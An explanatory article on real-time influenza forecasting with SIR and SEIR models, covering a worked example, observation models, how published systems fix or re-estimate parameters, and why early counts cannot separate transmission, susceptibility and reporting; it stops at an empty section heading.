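# Fixed and re-estimated parameters in real-time epidemic forecasting

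## How a compartmental model forecasts an epidemic season

Epidemic forecasting means predicting, during an outbreak, how many people will fall ill and when. Its most common subject is seasonal influenza, which returns to temperate countries every winter but peaks at different times. In the Northern Hemisphere, the peak can come as early as October or as late as April, according to the UCAR news item *Flu outbreaks predicted with weather forecast techniques* (2012). A hospital that knew the date a month ahead could plan its staffing around it.

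Many forecasters use a compartmental model, which divides a population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and describes the flows between them. They refit the model every week as new case counts arrive. Some of the model's parameters describe the infection itself, such as how long a person stays infectious, and forecasters usually carry these over from one season to the next. Others depend on the population, including how many people are still immune, how much people mix, and how many of the sick see a doctor and get tested. Forecasters have to re-estimate these each year, and they have very little data at the start of a season.

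### The SIR and SEIR equations

The simplest compartmental model in common use is the SIR model. Susceptible people can catch the infection, infectious people can pass it on, and recovered people can do neither for the rest of the season. Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024), in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*, used this model on French surveillance data from 1985 to 2019. With $s$, $i$ and $r$ for the proportions of the population in each group, the equations are:

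$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate, the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share $s$ of the population is susceptible, so each infectious person infects $\beta s$ people per day. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious, and $1/\gamma$ is the average infectious period. Andronico and colleagues set that period to 2.6 days, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.38 per day.

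The equations describe a closed population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so they leave out households, schools and travel. This is crude, but it leaves few unknowns to estimate, which helps when a forecaster has only a handful of weekly counts.

An infectious person who infects $\beta$ people per day for $1/\gamma$ days infects $\beta/\gamma$ people in all. This is the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, and it applies to a population with no immunity. Influenza never meets such a population in an ordinary winter, so the more useful quantity is the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects given current immunity and behaviour. In the SIR model it is

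$$R_e = R_0 \, s$$

and it falls as $s$ falls. The value of $s$ at the start of the season is called the susceptible fraction.

Biggerstaff, Cauchemez and colleagues (2014), in *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, collected 47 published values for seasonal influenza and found a median of 1.28, with the middle half between 1.19 and 1.37. (The 47 mix basic and effective numbers, so the median is only a rough guide to either.)

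People who catch influenza are not infectious straight away. The SEIR model allows for this with one more group, $e$, for "exposed". The name is a little misleading, since these people already carry the infection and just cannot pass it on yet:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = \beta s i - \sigma e, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \sigma e - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i$$

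The new quantity $1/\sigma$ is the average latent period, the time between catching the infection and becoming infectious. *Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts* (Moss, Zarebski and colleagues, 2019) used an SEIR model for four Australian cities. In the SIRS model used in *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, recovered people can lose their immunity and become susceptible again, and the transmission rate depends on humidity.

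### One season, worked through

This example follows an SIR epidemic in a hypothetical city of one million, where half the residents are susceptible and 100 are infectious on day zero. The infectious period is 2.6 days, and the effective reproduction number starts at 1.26, close to the median that Biggerstaff and colleagues found. Since $R_e = R_0 s$, the basic reproduction number is 1.26/0.5 = 2.52.

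In the first weeks the epidemic hardly dents the supply of susceptible people, so $s$ is nearly constant. The equation for infectious people can then be rearranged as

$$\frac{di}{dt} = (\beta s - \gamma)\, i = \gamma (R_e - 1)\, i$$

and anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. The growth rate $g$ is

$$g = \gamma (R_e - 1) = \frac{1.26 - 1}{2.6} = 0.10 \text{ per day}$$

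The doubling time is $\ln 2 / 0.10$, or 6.9 days, so counts double about once a week. In *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) give the same formula with the mean generation time in the denominator. The mean generation time is the average time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. In the SIR model, it equals the average infectious period.

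Adding a latent period of 1.5 days to the same infection slows the epidemic's early growth, because each case infects as many people as before, but later. In the SEIR model, the early growth rate $g$ satisfies $(1 + g/\sigma)(1 + g/\gamma) = R_e$. With $R_e$ still at 1.26, this gives $g = 0.06$ per day and a doubling time of more than 11 days. Two epidemics with the same reproduction number can therefore produce quite different weekly counts, and a forecaster needs separate information about the timing of infection to estimate the reproduction number from the growth rate.

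In the SIR city, growth soon begins to slow because infectious people meet fewer people who can still catch the virus, even though the virus and people's behaviour have not changed. By the time one in ten of the initially susceptible people has been infected, $R_e$ has fallen to 1.26 × 0.9 = 1.13. The growth rate has halved to 0.05 per day, and the doubling time is nearly two weeks.

The number of infectious people peaks when $R_e$ falls to 1, which happens when the susceptible group has shrunk to 1/1.26, or 79%, of its starting size. In this example, that happens around day 62, after about 103,000 infections, when about 11,500 people are infectious.

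After that, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and the epidemic declines. But it is far from over, because thousands of people are still infectious and most of the susceptible group can still be infected.

The eventual total follows from the equations too. Dividing the first SIR equation by the third removes time:

$$\frac{ds}{dr} = -R_0 \, s \quad \Rightarrow \quad s_{\text{end}} = s_{\text{start}} \, e^{-R_0 (r_{\text{end}} - r_{\text{start}})}$$

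At the end nobody is infectious, so everyone who left the susceptible group is now in the recovered group (the 100 people who started the epidemic are too few to matter). Write $z$ for the share of initially susceptible people who catch the infection at some point. Then the increase in $r$ equals $z \, s_{\text{start}}$, and since $R_0 \, s_{\text{start}}$ is the initial $R_e$,

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_e z}$$

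We can find $z$ by trial and error, since ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. With $R_e = 1.26$, substituting $z = 0.30$ into the right-hand side gives 0.31, which is higher than the value substituted, and $z = 0.40$ gives 0.396, which is lower. Substituting 0.38 gives 0.38, so about 38% of the initially susceptible people are eventually infected. That is roughly 190,000 people, or 19% of the city, and nearly 90,000 of them are infected after the peak. For comparison, Biggerstaff and colleagues estimate that influenza infects 5% to 20% of the US population each year.

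Small differences in the reproduction number, even within the range of ordinary influenza seasons, greatly change how fast an epidemic grows and how many people it infects. At 1.19, the 25th percentile of published values, counts double every nine or ten days and the epidemic infects 30% of those initially susceptible. At 1.37, counts double in under five days and the epidemic infects 49%.

### From infections to reported cases

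Nobody observes $s$ or $i$ directly. Most people with influenza have mild symptoms or none, and only some of the others see a doctor who reports to a surveillance system. A forecasting system therefore needs an observation model, which links modelled infections to reported cases. The main parameter of this model is the observation probability, the chance that an infected person appears in the counts.

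Andronico and colleagues multiplied each week's simulated infections by this probability and assumed that the reported figure would follow a bell curve around the result, with a wider spread when counts were high. Moss and colleagues also allowed for background cases, which appear in the data even outside influenza epidemics, and modelled the noise with a negative binomial distribution, which never produces negative counts and can allow more scatter than chance alone would give.

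Suppose that 2% of infections in the example city are reported to the surveillance system. The first week's roughly 500 infections produce about 10 reports, and the next two weeks produce about 20 and just under 40. In the busiest week, about two months in, some 31,000 people are infected and about 620 are reported. In the third week, a forecaster has to forecast that peak weekly count from three small, noisy counts.

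The usual approach is to simulate many epidemics with different starting values and favour those that agree with the data so far. Andronico and colleagues began each season with simulations in which between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 people were infectious, up to 30% of the population was immune, and $R_0$ was between 0.1 and 2.0. From early October they used each new weekly count to reweight or adjust the simulations, then ran them forward to the following spring. They did this 33 times per season.

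The starting ranges are wide because forecasters know little about the true values. At a growth rate of 0.10 per day, an epidemic that starts with ten times as many infectious people peaks about 23 days sooner, all else being equal.

### What counts as a forecast

Andronico and colleagues scored their system on six targets typical of the field: the counts one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week of the peak, and the size of the peak. Some forecasters also predict when the season will start.

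"One week ahead" usually means one week after the latest data, not one week after today. Ray (2021), in slides on predictive modelling for public health, shows the four weekly targets of the US influenza challenges as two weeks in the recent past and two in the near future. Nowcasts are predictions for weeks that have already happened but whose reports are still incomplete.

The targets also depend on different things. Early in the example season, a forecaster who knows that counts are doubling weekly can estimate next week's count reasonably well without knowing how many people are susceptible. The size of the peak depends directly on that number, which the early counts barely reflect, because the peak comes when the susceptible group has shrunk far enough.

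A forecast is easy to confuse with a retrospective fit. Once a season has ended, a modeller can often adjust the parameters of an SIR model until its curve fits the data rather well, but a good fit is no evidence that the model would have predicted the season in advance. Chretien, George and colleagues (2014) excluded from their review, *Influenza Forecasting in Human Populations*, every study that had not checked its forecasts against independent data, on the grounds that using the same data for fitting and testing inflates estimates of predictive skill.

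Researchers often test a model with retrospective forecasts. They take a past season, hide the data after a certain week, fit the model to the rest and run it forward. *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale* describes this method, with a new forecast for each successive week of the season. It is a much fairer test than measuring the model's fit, but still easier than forecasting live. Andronico and colleagues point out that they used the final, corrected counts, whereas live forecasters get late and provisional ones, so their results may overstate the models' accuracy in practice.

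A scenario, by contrast, gives the expected course of an epidemic if certain conditions hold. Ray's examples are public health interventions, vaccination campaigns and the arrival of new strains. The scenario's author need not think the conditions likely. In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski argues for distinguishing scenarios from forecasts because people change an epidemic when they cut their contacts or get vaccinated, whereas carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain. If a scenario assumes that nobody reacts and people then do, the gap between the scenario and the actual counts is not a forecasting error.

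### How weekly refitting came into use

The method came from weather forecasting, where meteorologists constantly correct their models with new observations, a technique called data assimilation. In 2012, Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University and Alicia Karspeck of the National Center for Atmospheric Research applied it to influenza. They used estimates of flu-like illness based on Google searches in New York City, from the winters of 2003–04 to 2008–09, to make retrospective forecasts for each week. UCAR reported that the technique could predict the timing of the peak more than seven weeks ahead.

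They began forecasting in real time that same winter. *Week 49 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2012) predicted that influenza in New York would peak in two weeks. Two weeks before, the same system had predicted a peak in six or seven weeks, so the predicted date had moved two or three weeks earlier.

The live season also exposed a weakness that the retrospective work had not. The team multiplied its surveillance figures by five to estimate infections, because that factor had given roughly the best average results for the 2003–04 to 2011–12 seasons. By January it was clear that many of the predicted peaks were too early. In Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2013), *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, the team wrote that it suspected a more severe strain was causing a larger share of infected people to see a doctor, which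 would make five too high.

This kind of work was still rare. Chretien and colleagues searched the literature in December 2013 and found 35 influenza forecasting studies published since 2000 that met their criteria. Seventeen used epidemiological models, and only five used data assimilation to update their forecasts.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had announced a public forecasting challenge the month before. *Results from the … Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016) calls it the first nationally coordinated effort to forecast a US influenza season. Every two weeks from December to March, contestants submitted forecasts of the start of the season, its length, the peak week, and the highest weekly percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Nine teams completed all the requirements, and Shaman's team won.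 Four of the nine used mechanistic models, which represent transmission explicitly, and five used purely statistical methods.

The US forecasting effort later became known as FluSight, and its forecast target has changed. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) assesses forecasts of the new target, hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. To forecast these admissions, a compartmental model needs a new observation probability, the chance that an infected person is admitted to hospital and tests positive there. This is far smaller than the chance that an infected person visits a doctor.

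## Which parameters stay fixed and which are re-estimated

Forecasters can carry over infection-specific parameters, such as the infectious period, and re-estimate population-dependent ones, such as the susceptible fraction. Many also tune some parameters, often including the observation probability, to a particular place. They find the values that would have forecast its past seasons best, then hold those values for the whole of the new season. Teams differ in whether they fix a given parameter across seasons, tune it on earlier seasons or update it every week.

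### The timing of infection

The most direct evidence on timing comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers and test their nasal washings daily. *Time lines of infection and disease in human influenza* (Carrat, Vergu and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 56 such studies with 1,280 participants. On average, the volunteers began shedding virus about a day after infection. Shedding peaked on the second day and lasted 4.8 days.

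These figures suggest a latent period of one day and an infectious period of about five, and *Impact of temporal patterns in working contacts on epidemic spread* uses those values. *Impact of Emerging Antiviral Drug Resistance on Influenza Containment and Spread* instead uses one latent day and three infectious days, and Andronico and colleagues used 2.6 infectious days with no latent period.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because people shed most of their virus early, and so probably pass on most infections early too. Assuming that infectiousness is proportional to shedding, Carrat and colleagues calculated a mean generation time of 2.5 days, about half the duration of shedding. In an SIR model, the infectious period is also the generation time, so a modeller who wants infections to follow one another at the right pace has to choose a period near 2.5 days, even though people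 shed virus for longer.

Sometimes a parameter is fixed at a value chosen only for its effect on the model's behavior. *Mitigation Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Italy* sets the infectious period in its SEIR model to 1.5 days because this reproduces the growth rate of a more detailed model, in which people could stay infectious for up to 10 days.

The same recovery rate can also imply different infectious periods in different models. *Exploiting routinely collected severe case data to monitor and predict influenza outbreaks*, which uses intensive-care admissions in England, fixes the recovery rate at 0.5797 per day. Its model has two infectious stages, so if people leave each at that rate, the average infectious period is 3.45 days. A forecaster who copied the rate into a plain SIR model, which has only one infectious stage, would get an average of 1.7 days.

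The latent period is easy to confuse with the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. Lessler, Reich and colleagues put the median incubation period at 1.4 days for influenza A and 0.6 days for influenza B. In the volunteer studies, shedding preceded symptoms by about a day, so a modeller who uses the incubation period as the latent period will probably overestimate the latent period. Community data may suggest an even shorter latent period than the volunteer studies do. *Impact of weekday social contact patterns* (2012) estimates it at 0.04 to 0.60 days from the weekday pattern of 2009 pandemic cases at one hospital in Santiago, Chile.

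These quantities depend on the people infected as well as on the virus. Nearly all the volunteers were adults under 50, chosen because they had few antibodies, and some studies suggested that partly immune people shed less virus, and for a shorter time. Carrat and colleagues found no comparable experiments on children or elderly people. The quantities also depend on behaviour, because a person who goes to bed on the second day of illness has fewer chances to infect others after that.

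The generation interval depends on the state of the epidemic. When several infectious people could infect the same person, whoever does so first sets the interval, so the average gets shorter (Kenah, Lipsitch and Robins, 2007, *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis*). The measured interval also depends on the direction of contact tracing. In a growing epidemic, most infectious people caught the virus recently, so tracing back from new cases to their sources finds too many short intervals. Champredon and Dushoff (2015) warn in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* that using the wrong kind of interval in a model can give the wrong reproduction number.

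### Transmission, immunity and the first infections

The transmission rate $\beta$ has no comparable experimental basis. It is the number of people an infectious person meets each day multiplied by the chance of passing on the virus at each meeting. That chance depends largely on the virus, though also on conditions such as humidity, while the number of meetings depends on how people live. The basic reproduction number is $\beta$ multiplied by the infectious period, so it also depends on both the virus and people's behaviour. In the example city, a fall of one fifth in daily contacts would cut the effective reproduction number from 1.26 to 1.01, and the epidemic would almost stop growing without any change in the virus.

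Some modellers represent changes in transmission explicitly. The English model includes a factor that scales transmission when schools close. *Influenza illness averted by influenza vaccination among school year children in Beijing* lets the transmission rate take three different values in successive parts of the season.

In *Predictive Validation of an Influenza Spread Model*, Hyder, Buckeridge and Leung (2013) adapted an existing model of the United States and Great Britain, which simulates individual people instead of compartments, to Montreal. They kept the latent period and the curve of infectiousness over time, which they thought unlikely to differ in another modern North American city. They re-estimated the transmission coefficients and changed the assumptions about immunity.

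A published $R_0$ is also hard to reuse in another model, because it depends on how many people the modeller counted as susceptible. In *Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data*, Moss, Zarebski and colleagues (2016) treated the whole population as susceptible. They knew this was untrue but argued that it did not harm the forecasts, since adding immunity would only raise $R_0$ and rescale the observation probability, leaving the effective reproduction number unchanged.

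*Characterising seasonal influenza epidemiology using primary care surveillance data* instead estimates how many people are susceptible, and its $R_0$ values are much higher. The median is 3.93 for seasons dominated by the H3N2 subtype of influenza A. For one of those seasons, the most likely combination was an $R_0$ of 4.71 with 22% of people susceptible. Without the model's seasonal adjustment, these values give an effective reproduction number of only 1.04.

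There is little independent evidence on the susceptible fraction. *Pandemic Dynamics and the Breakdown of Herd Immunity* puts it at about one third at the start of a season, but derives this from an assumed attack rate (the share of the population infected during the season) rather than from measured immunity. Andronico and colleagues assumed that at least 70% were susceptible. If only a third were, an effective reproduction number of 1.26 would require an $R_0$ of about 3.8, nearly twice the highest starting value in the French model. A forecaster who borrows either the susceptible fraction or $R_0$ from a study therefore has to borrow both.

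Nobody measures the number of infections at the start of the season. The English model allows anything from zero to 10,000 infectious people in a population of about 54 million. Moss and colleagues gave each day a small probability of a first exposure. Both approaches use the data to estimate when the epidemic began.

### Observation probability, background cases and noise

The volunteer studies give a rough upper limit for the observation probability. About two thirds of the infected volunteers had symptoms, and 35% had a temperature of 37.8 °C or more. The French surveillance network counts only patients with sudden fever above 39 °C, muscle pain and respiratory signs. If infections in the community resemble those in the experiments, most infected adults could not be counted, even if they all saw a doctor.

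The share of people who see a doctor varies from place to place, so forecasters often choose the observation probability by tuning. Moss and colleagues tried 640 combinations of observation probability, background rate and noise, using estimates of flu-like illness from Google searches for 2006 to 2014. They ranked each combination by how well it predicted the date of the peak during the eight weeks before it. Forecasts were most accurate with an observation probability of 5%.

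The background rate that gave the best forecasts was 300 cases per 100,000 visits to a general practitioner (GP), well above the average of about 185 that Google reported between November and April, outside the Australian influenza season. Other respiratory infections also increase in winter, which may explain some of the difference. But the rate was chosen because it forecast well, so it is not necessarily an accurate estimate of the true background rate.

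Background cases can outnumber influenza cases early in an epidemic. Melbourne residents each made about 5.6 GP visits a year, so a background rate of 300 cases per 100,000 visits would produce roughly 320 cases a week in a city of one million. In the third week of the running example, influenza would add fewer than 100, even with an observation probability of 5%.

Shaman's group at Columbia University instead removed much of the background from the data. *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza* multiplies the estimated rate of flu-like illness by the percentage of tested patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. The result measures influenza more closely, but the forecaster also depends on the laboratory figures.

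The noise setting determines how heavily the forecaster penalizes a mismatch between a simulated epidemic and a reported count. In a negative binomial distribution with mean $\mu$ and dispersion parameter $k$, the variance is $\mu + \mu^2/k$, so a smaller $k$ means more scatter. For an expected count of 620, the standard deviation is about 200 if $k$ is 10 but only 32 if $k$ is 1,000. Moss and colleagues got the best results with $k = 10$. They found that $k = 1$ made the forecasts too vague, while with $k = 1{,}000$ the system often rejected nearly all of its simulated epidemics because they didn't match the data closely enough.

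Tuning can also lead to overconfidence when settings are tested on the same data used to choose them. Andronico and colleagues chose their observation probability and noise settings using 25 past seasons and tested them on eight others. Moss and colleagues chose and assessed their settings on the same nine years, so their Melbourne results probably overstate how well those settings would work in a new season.

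### How five systems divide the parameters

Two other systems estimate the infectious period instead of fixing it. In one, from the Columbia group, Yang, Lipsitch and Shaman (*Inference of seasonal and pandemic influenza transmission dynamics*, 2015) estimated the infectious period together with susceptibility and $R_0$ for 115 US cities.

Rama, Santin and colleagues (2026) tested the SIR-INN model on Italian data in *Forecasting seasonal influenza epidemics with physics-informed neural networks*. They trained a neural network once, on simulated epidemics, to reproduce the solutions of the SIR equations. Each week they estimate the transmission rate and recovery rate from the latest five weekly counts, without using the previous week's estimates. A third parameter, the alignment time, shifts the epidemic curve in time to match the data. The model starts with one infectious person in a million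 and everyone else susceptible. It has no separate observation probability, because Rama and colleagues compared the modelled share of people newly infected directly with the reported rate of illness.

| System | Latent and infectious periods | Set in advance for the place or season | Estimated from the current season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne SEIR model, Moss and colleagues | Both start from broad priors | Observation probability, background rate and noise, tuned on 2006–14; everyone susceptible at the start | Transmission, latent and infectious periods, and the number of people in each group |
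| French SIR model, Andronico and colleagues | Infectious period fixed at 2.6 days; no latent period | Observation probability and noise, tuned on 25 seasons | $R_0$ and the numbers of susceptible and infectious people |
| English intensive-care model | Latency rate fixed at 1 and recovery rate at 0.5797 per day | Population size | Susceptible fraction, initial infections, transmission rate, school-closure factor, probability of intensive-care admission, noise |
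| Columbia SIRS model, Yang and colleagues | Infectious period estimated; no latent period | Multiplier linking infections to surveillance data (five in the 2012–13 live forecasts) | Susceptible fraction, $R_0$ and infectious period |
| Italian SIR-INN, Rama and colleagues | Recovery rate re-estimated; no latent period | Effective population of one million, everyone but one person susceptible | Transmission rate, recovery rate and alignment time |

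Only the French and English models fix the timing of infection outright. The English model estimates its observation probability, the chance that an infected person enters intensive care, from the current season, while the French and Melbourne teams set theirs beforehand.

The teams trust some parameters more than others. If no simulated epidemic fits the counts during a live season, Moss and colleagues recommend adjusting the observation model first, because the properties of seasonal influenza strains are relatively well known.

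### What happens if the fixed value is wrong

The main reason to fix the infectious period is that it leaves one fewer parameter to estimate from the first few counts. But if the fixed value is wrong, it will distort the estimates of all the other parameters.

Parag and colleagues point out that a forecaster can calculate the growth rate from the counts alone, so this error does not affect it. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) gives the general formula for converting the growth rate into a reproduction number.

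Their derivation starts from the fact that today's new infections all come from people infected earlier. Let $w(a)$ be the distribution of generation intervals, so that someone infected $a$ days ago causes $R\,w(a)$ new infections per day now. If new infections grow at rate $g$, the number $a$ days ago was $e^{-ga}$ times today's number. Adding up the contributions from every past day must give today's number, so

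$$1 = R \int_0^\infty e^{-ga}\, w(a)\, da \quad \Rightarrow \quad R = \frac{1}{\int_0^\infty e^{-ga}\, w(a)\, da}$$

In the SIR model, generation intervals follow an exponential distribution with mean $T$, and the formula reduces to $R = 1 + gT$. In the SEIR model, it becomes $R = (1 + g/\sigma)(1 + g/\gamma)$, the product used earlier. If every generation interval lasted exactly $T$ days, the formula would be $R = e^{gT}$.

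That last expression is the highest reproduction number compatible with a given growth rate and mean interval. Variation in the intervals speeds up an epidemic because early infections start their own chains of transmission sooner, which more than makes up for the late ones. A lower reproduction number therefore produces the same growth.

Wallinga and Lipsitch applied the formulas to the 1918 pandemic, using a growth rate of 0.20 per day from US cities and a mean generation interval of 2.85 days from Japanese households. The SIR formula gave a reproduction number of 1.57 and the SEIR formula gave 1.65. The observed distribution of household intervals gave 1.73, close to the upper bound of 1.77.

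Seasonal influenza usually grows more slowly, so the shape of the distribution matters less. The mathematics magazine Plus gives a convenient formula for generation times that follow a gamma distribution:

$$R = (1 + \kappa g T)^{1/\kappa}$$

The parameter $\kappa$ measures how widely the intervals vary around their mean. A value of 1 gives the SIR result, and values close to zero approach the upper bound. With growth of 0.10 per day and a mean interval of 2.6 days, the reproduction number ranges only from 1.26 to 1.30.

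The mean itself has a larger effect. Suppose that the forecaster in the example city sees the same growth of 0.10 per day but assumes an infectious period of 4 days instead of 2.6. The inferred reproduction number becomes

$$R_e = 1 + 0.10 \times 4 = 1.40$$

instead of 1.26. The final-size equation then predicts that 51% of the initially susceptible people will be infected, up from 38%. In the city, that means about 255,000 infections instead of 190,000, although the early counts are the same.

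If half the population is susceptible and surveillance detects 2% of infections, the forecast for the busiest week rises from about 620 reports to about 820. The date of the peak moves by only a few days, because the epidemic grows just as fast but reaches a higher peak. A wrong infectious period therefore affects a hospital's estimate of how many beds it needs more than its estimate of when it will need them.

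Leaving out the latent period can cause as large an error. If the infection actually has a latent period of 1.5 days and an infectious period of 2.6 days, growth of 0.10 per day implies a reproduction number of 1.15 × 1.26, or 1.45. The epidemic would then infect 55% of those initially susceptible.

In the SIR formula, $R_e - 1 = gT$, so an infectious period that is 54% too long puts the inferred reproduction number 54% too far from 1. This makes the virus look too transmissible before the peak, when cases are rising, and not transmissible enough afterwards. For example, when cases are falling by 5% per day, the reproduction number is 0.87 with a period of 2.6 days but 0.80 with a period of 4 days.

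Hyder and colleagues fitted the 1998–99 Montreal season under two assumptions about the mean generation time. With a mean of 2.6 days, the average reproduction number was about 1.7. With 3.2 days, it was 1.8 or 2.0, depending on the assumed immunity. The two versions also had differently shaped infectiousness curves and separately fitted transmission coefficients, so the mean generation time may not explain all of the difference in reproduction numbers.

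These calculations hold the susceptible fraction and observation probability constant. If a system also estimates them, changes in their values can partly mask the error, so a good fit to the early counts does not rule it out.

### Differences between subtypes and seasons

A single fixed infectious period is hard to defend for influenza because the viruses seem to differ. In the volunteer studies, the mean generation time was 2.3 days for H1N1, 3.1 days for H3N2 and 3.4 days for influenza B. In an SIR model with growth of 0.10 per day, these values imply reproduction numbers of 1.23, 1.31 and 1.34, and final sizes of 35%, 43% and 46% of the initially susceptible population. A forecaster who uses the same generation time every year risks an error that changes with the dominant virus. However, the differences between viruses are uncertain, as estimates from individual studies ranged from 1.5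 to 2.7 days for H1N1 and from 2.2 to 4.0 days for H3N2.

Estimates of the effective reproduction number differ little between influenza subtypes. *Tracking Seasonal Influenza Trends in South Tyrol During 2022/2023* uses viral genomes from the Italian province to estimate highest values of 1.24 for H3N2, 1.19 for H1N1 and 1.15 for influenza B. The intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance, but if the difference is real, going from 1.15 to 1.24 would raise the share of susceptible people infected over the whole epidemic from 25% to 36%.

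Rama and colleagues also found little change between seasons. Average $R_0$ was 1.13 in 2023–24 and 1.14 in 2024–25, although the second season peaked about a month later. The median recovery rate stayed near 0.27 per day, an infectious period of about 3.7 days. Rama and colleagues caution that this stability, though encouraging, does not prove that the data can identify the parameters. The transmission and recovery rates also stayed fairly close to the middle of the ranges the team allowed, which could happen even if the data contained little information about them.

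The susceptible fraction seems to vary much more. *Is the impact of childhood influenza vaccination less than expected* fits a model to ten influenza seasons between 2003–04 and 2013–14 and finds that the susceptible fraction differed considerably by season and subtype. Within a single subtype, especially H1N1, it could change a good deal from one season to the next. Yang and colleagues, studying the seasons from 2003–04 to 2012–13, including the 2009 pandemic, found differences between cities as well as between years. These differences are a good reason to re-estimate susceptibility, and to do so separately for each subtype where the data allow it, as *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong* does.

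### Using a prior instead of a fixed value

A forecaster who is unsure of the infectious period can give it a narrow prior, a probability distribution concentrated on plausible values. For H3N2, the range of 2.2 to 4.0 days from the volunteer studies would be a reasonable starting point. With growth of 0.10 per day, this range corresponds to reproduction numbers from 1.22 to 1.40. Simulations that draw from it produce a wider forecast of the epidemic's size than a fixed value would, because they include the uncertainty about the infectious period.

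The season's data may do little to narrow a parameter's prior range. *Characterising seasonal influenza epidemiology using primary care surveillance data* reports median estimates of 3.97 days for the infectious period and 1.26 days for the latent period. These look plausible, but their uncertainty was wide and close to that of the priors. Weekly counts are too coarse to resolve differences of a day or less, so the estimates agreed with earlier studies largely because of the priors.

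A prior therefore mainly helps with the width of the prediction interval. Fixing the infectious period does little harm to a forecast of next week's count. To forecast the height of the peak or the season's total, however, the forecaster should at least rerun the model with other plausible values of the infectious period, because the prediction interval from a single fixed value leaves out an error that could be as large as the one in the example city.

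## Why early data cannot separate the parameters

Even if the forecaster has fixed the infectious period correctly, four parameters must still be estimated from a single series of weekly counts: the transmission rate, the susceptible fraction, the number of people infectious at the start and the observation probability. Quite different combinations of these parameters produce the same series. Some combinations remain indistinguishable all season, while others can be told apart only as the epidemic nears its peak, when a forecast of the peak is no longer of much use.

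### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* (Bergström, Favero and Britton, 2026) distinguishes structural from practical identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it, meaning that no two values produce the same noise-free curve. It is practically identifiable if the available data can determine it despite their noise, gaps and limited length. A parameter must be structurally identifiable to be practically identifiable.

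Chen, Rapti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* that more data or smaller measurement errors can fix a practical identifiability problem. A structural identifiability problem remains until the modeller changes the model or measures something else.

They also give one common definition of practical identifiability, that the parameter's estimate has a finite confidence interval. This is a weak requirement for forecasting. An interval of 1% to 20% for the observation probability is finite, but the expected number of infections behind a given count would still vary by a factor of 20.

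### An exact trade-off

Write $p$ for the observation probability and $N$ for the size of the population. In the SIR model, the expected number of reports per day is

$$y = p N \beta s i$$

because $\beta s i$ is the share of the population that catches the infection each day. Now take any positive number $c$. Multiply the transmission rate and the observation probability by $c$, and divide the susceptible and infectious fractions by $c$. The SIR equations for the new quantities are

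$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{s}{c}\right) = -(c\beta)\,\frac{s}{c}\,\frac{i}{c}, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{i}{c}\right) = (c\beta)\,\frac{s}{c}\,\frac{i}{c} - \gamma\,\frac{i}{c}$$

Multiplying both equations by $c$ gives back the original ones, so the rescaled epidemic is a valid SIR epidemic with the same recovery rate. Its expected reports are

$$(cp)\,N\,(c\beta)\,\frac{s}{c}\,\frac{i}{c} = p N \beta s i$$

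which is the same number as before, on every day of the season. The effective reproduction number does not change either, since $c\beta \times s/c = \beta s$. The basic reproduction number is $c$ times as large.

These three versions of the example city produce identical expected counts from the first week to the last:

| | $c = 0.5$ | Original city | $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible at the start | 100% | 50% | 25% |
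| Basic reproduction number | 1.26 | 2.52 | 5.04 |
| Observation probability | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Infectious on day zero | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Effective reproduction number | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Reports in the busiest week | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| Infections over the season | 380,000 | 190,000 | 95,000 |

The only mathematical limits on $c$ are that the susceptible fraction and the observation probability cannot exceed 100%. Even the values in the right-hand column are not unrealistic, since the study of primary care data in the previous section produced similar ones.

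Bergström and colleagues proved that, if the recovery rate is known, two parameter sets give the same curve of reported infectious people exactly when they have the same ratio $\beta/p$, the same product of $\beta$ and the share of people not immune at the start, and the same initial number of reported infectious people. So even a complete epidemic, recorded without noise, would not determine the three parameters. An independent measurement of any one of them, such as a survey of immunity, would determine the other two.

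Their illustration starts with an $R_0$ of 1.9, 30% of people immune and 40% of infections reported. By their theorem, a modeller who ignored the immunity would fit the same curve perfectly with an $R_0$ of 1.33, which is far too low, and a reporting probability of 28%. (The paper prints 1.14 and 24%, which have the right ratio but the wrong product.)

### The Melbourne model's susceptible population

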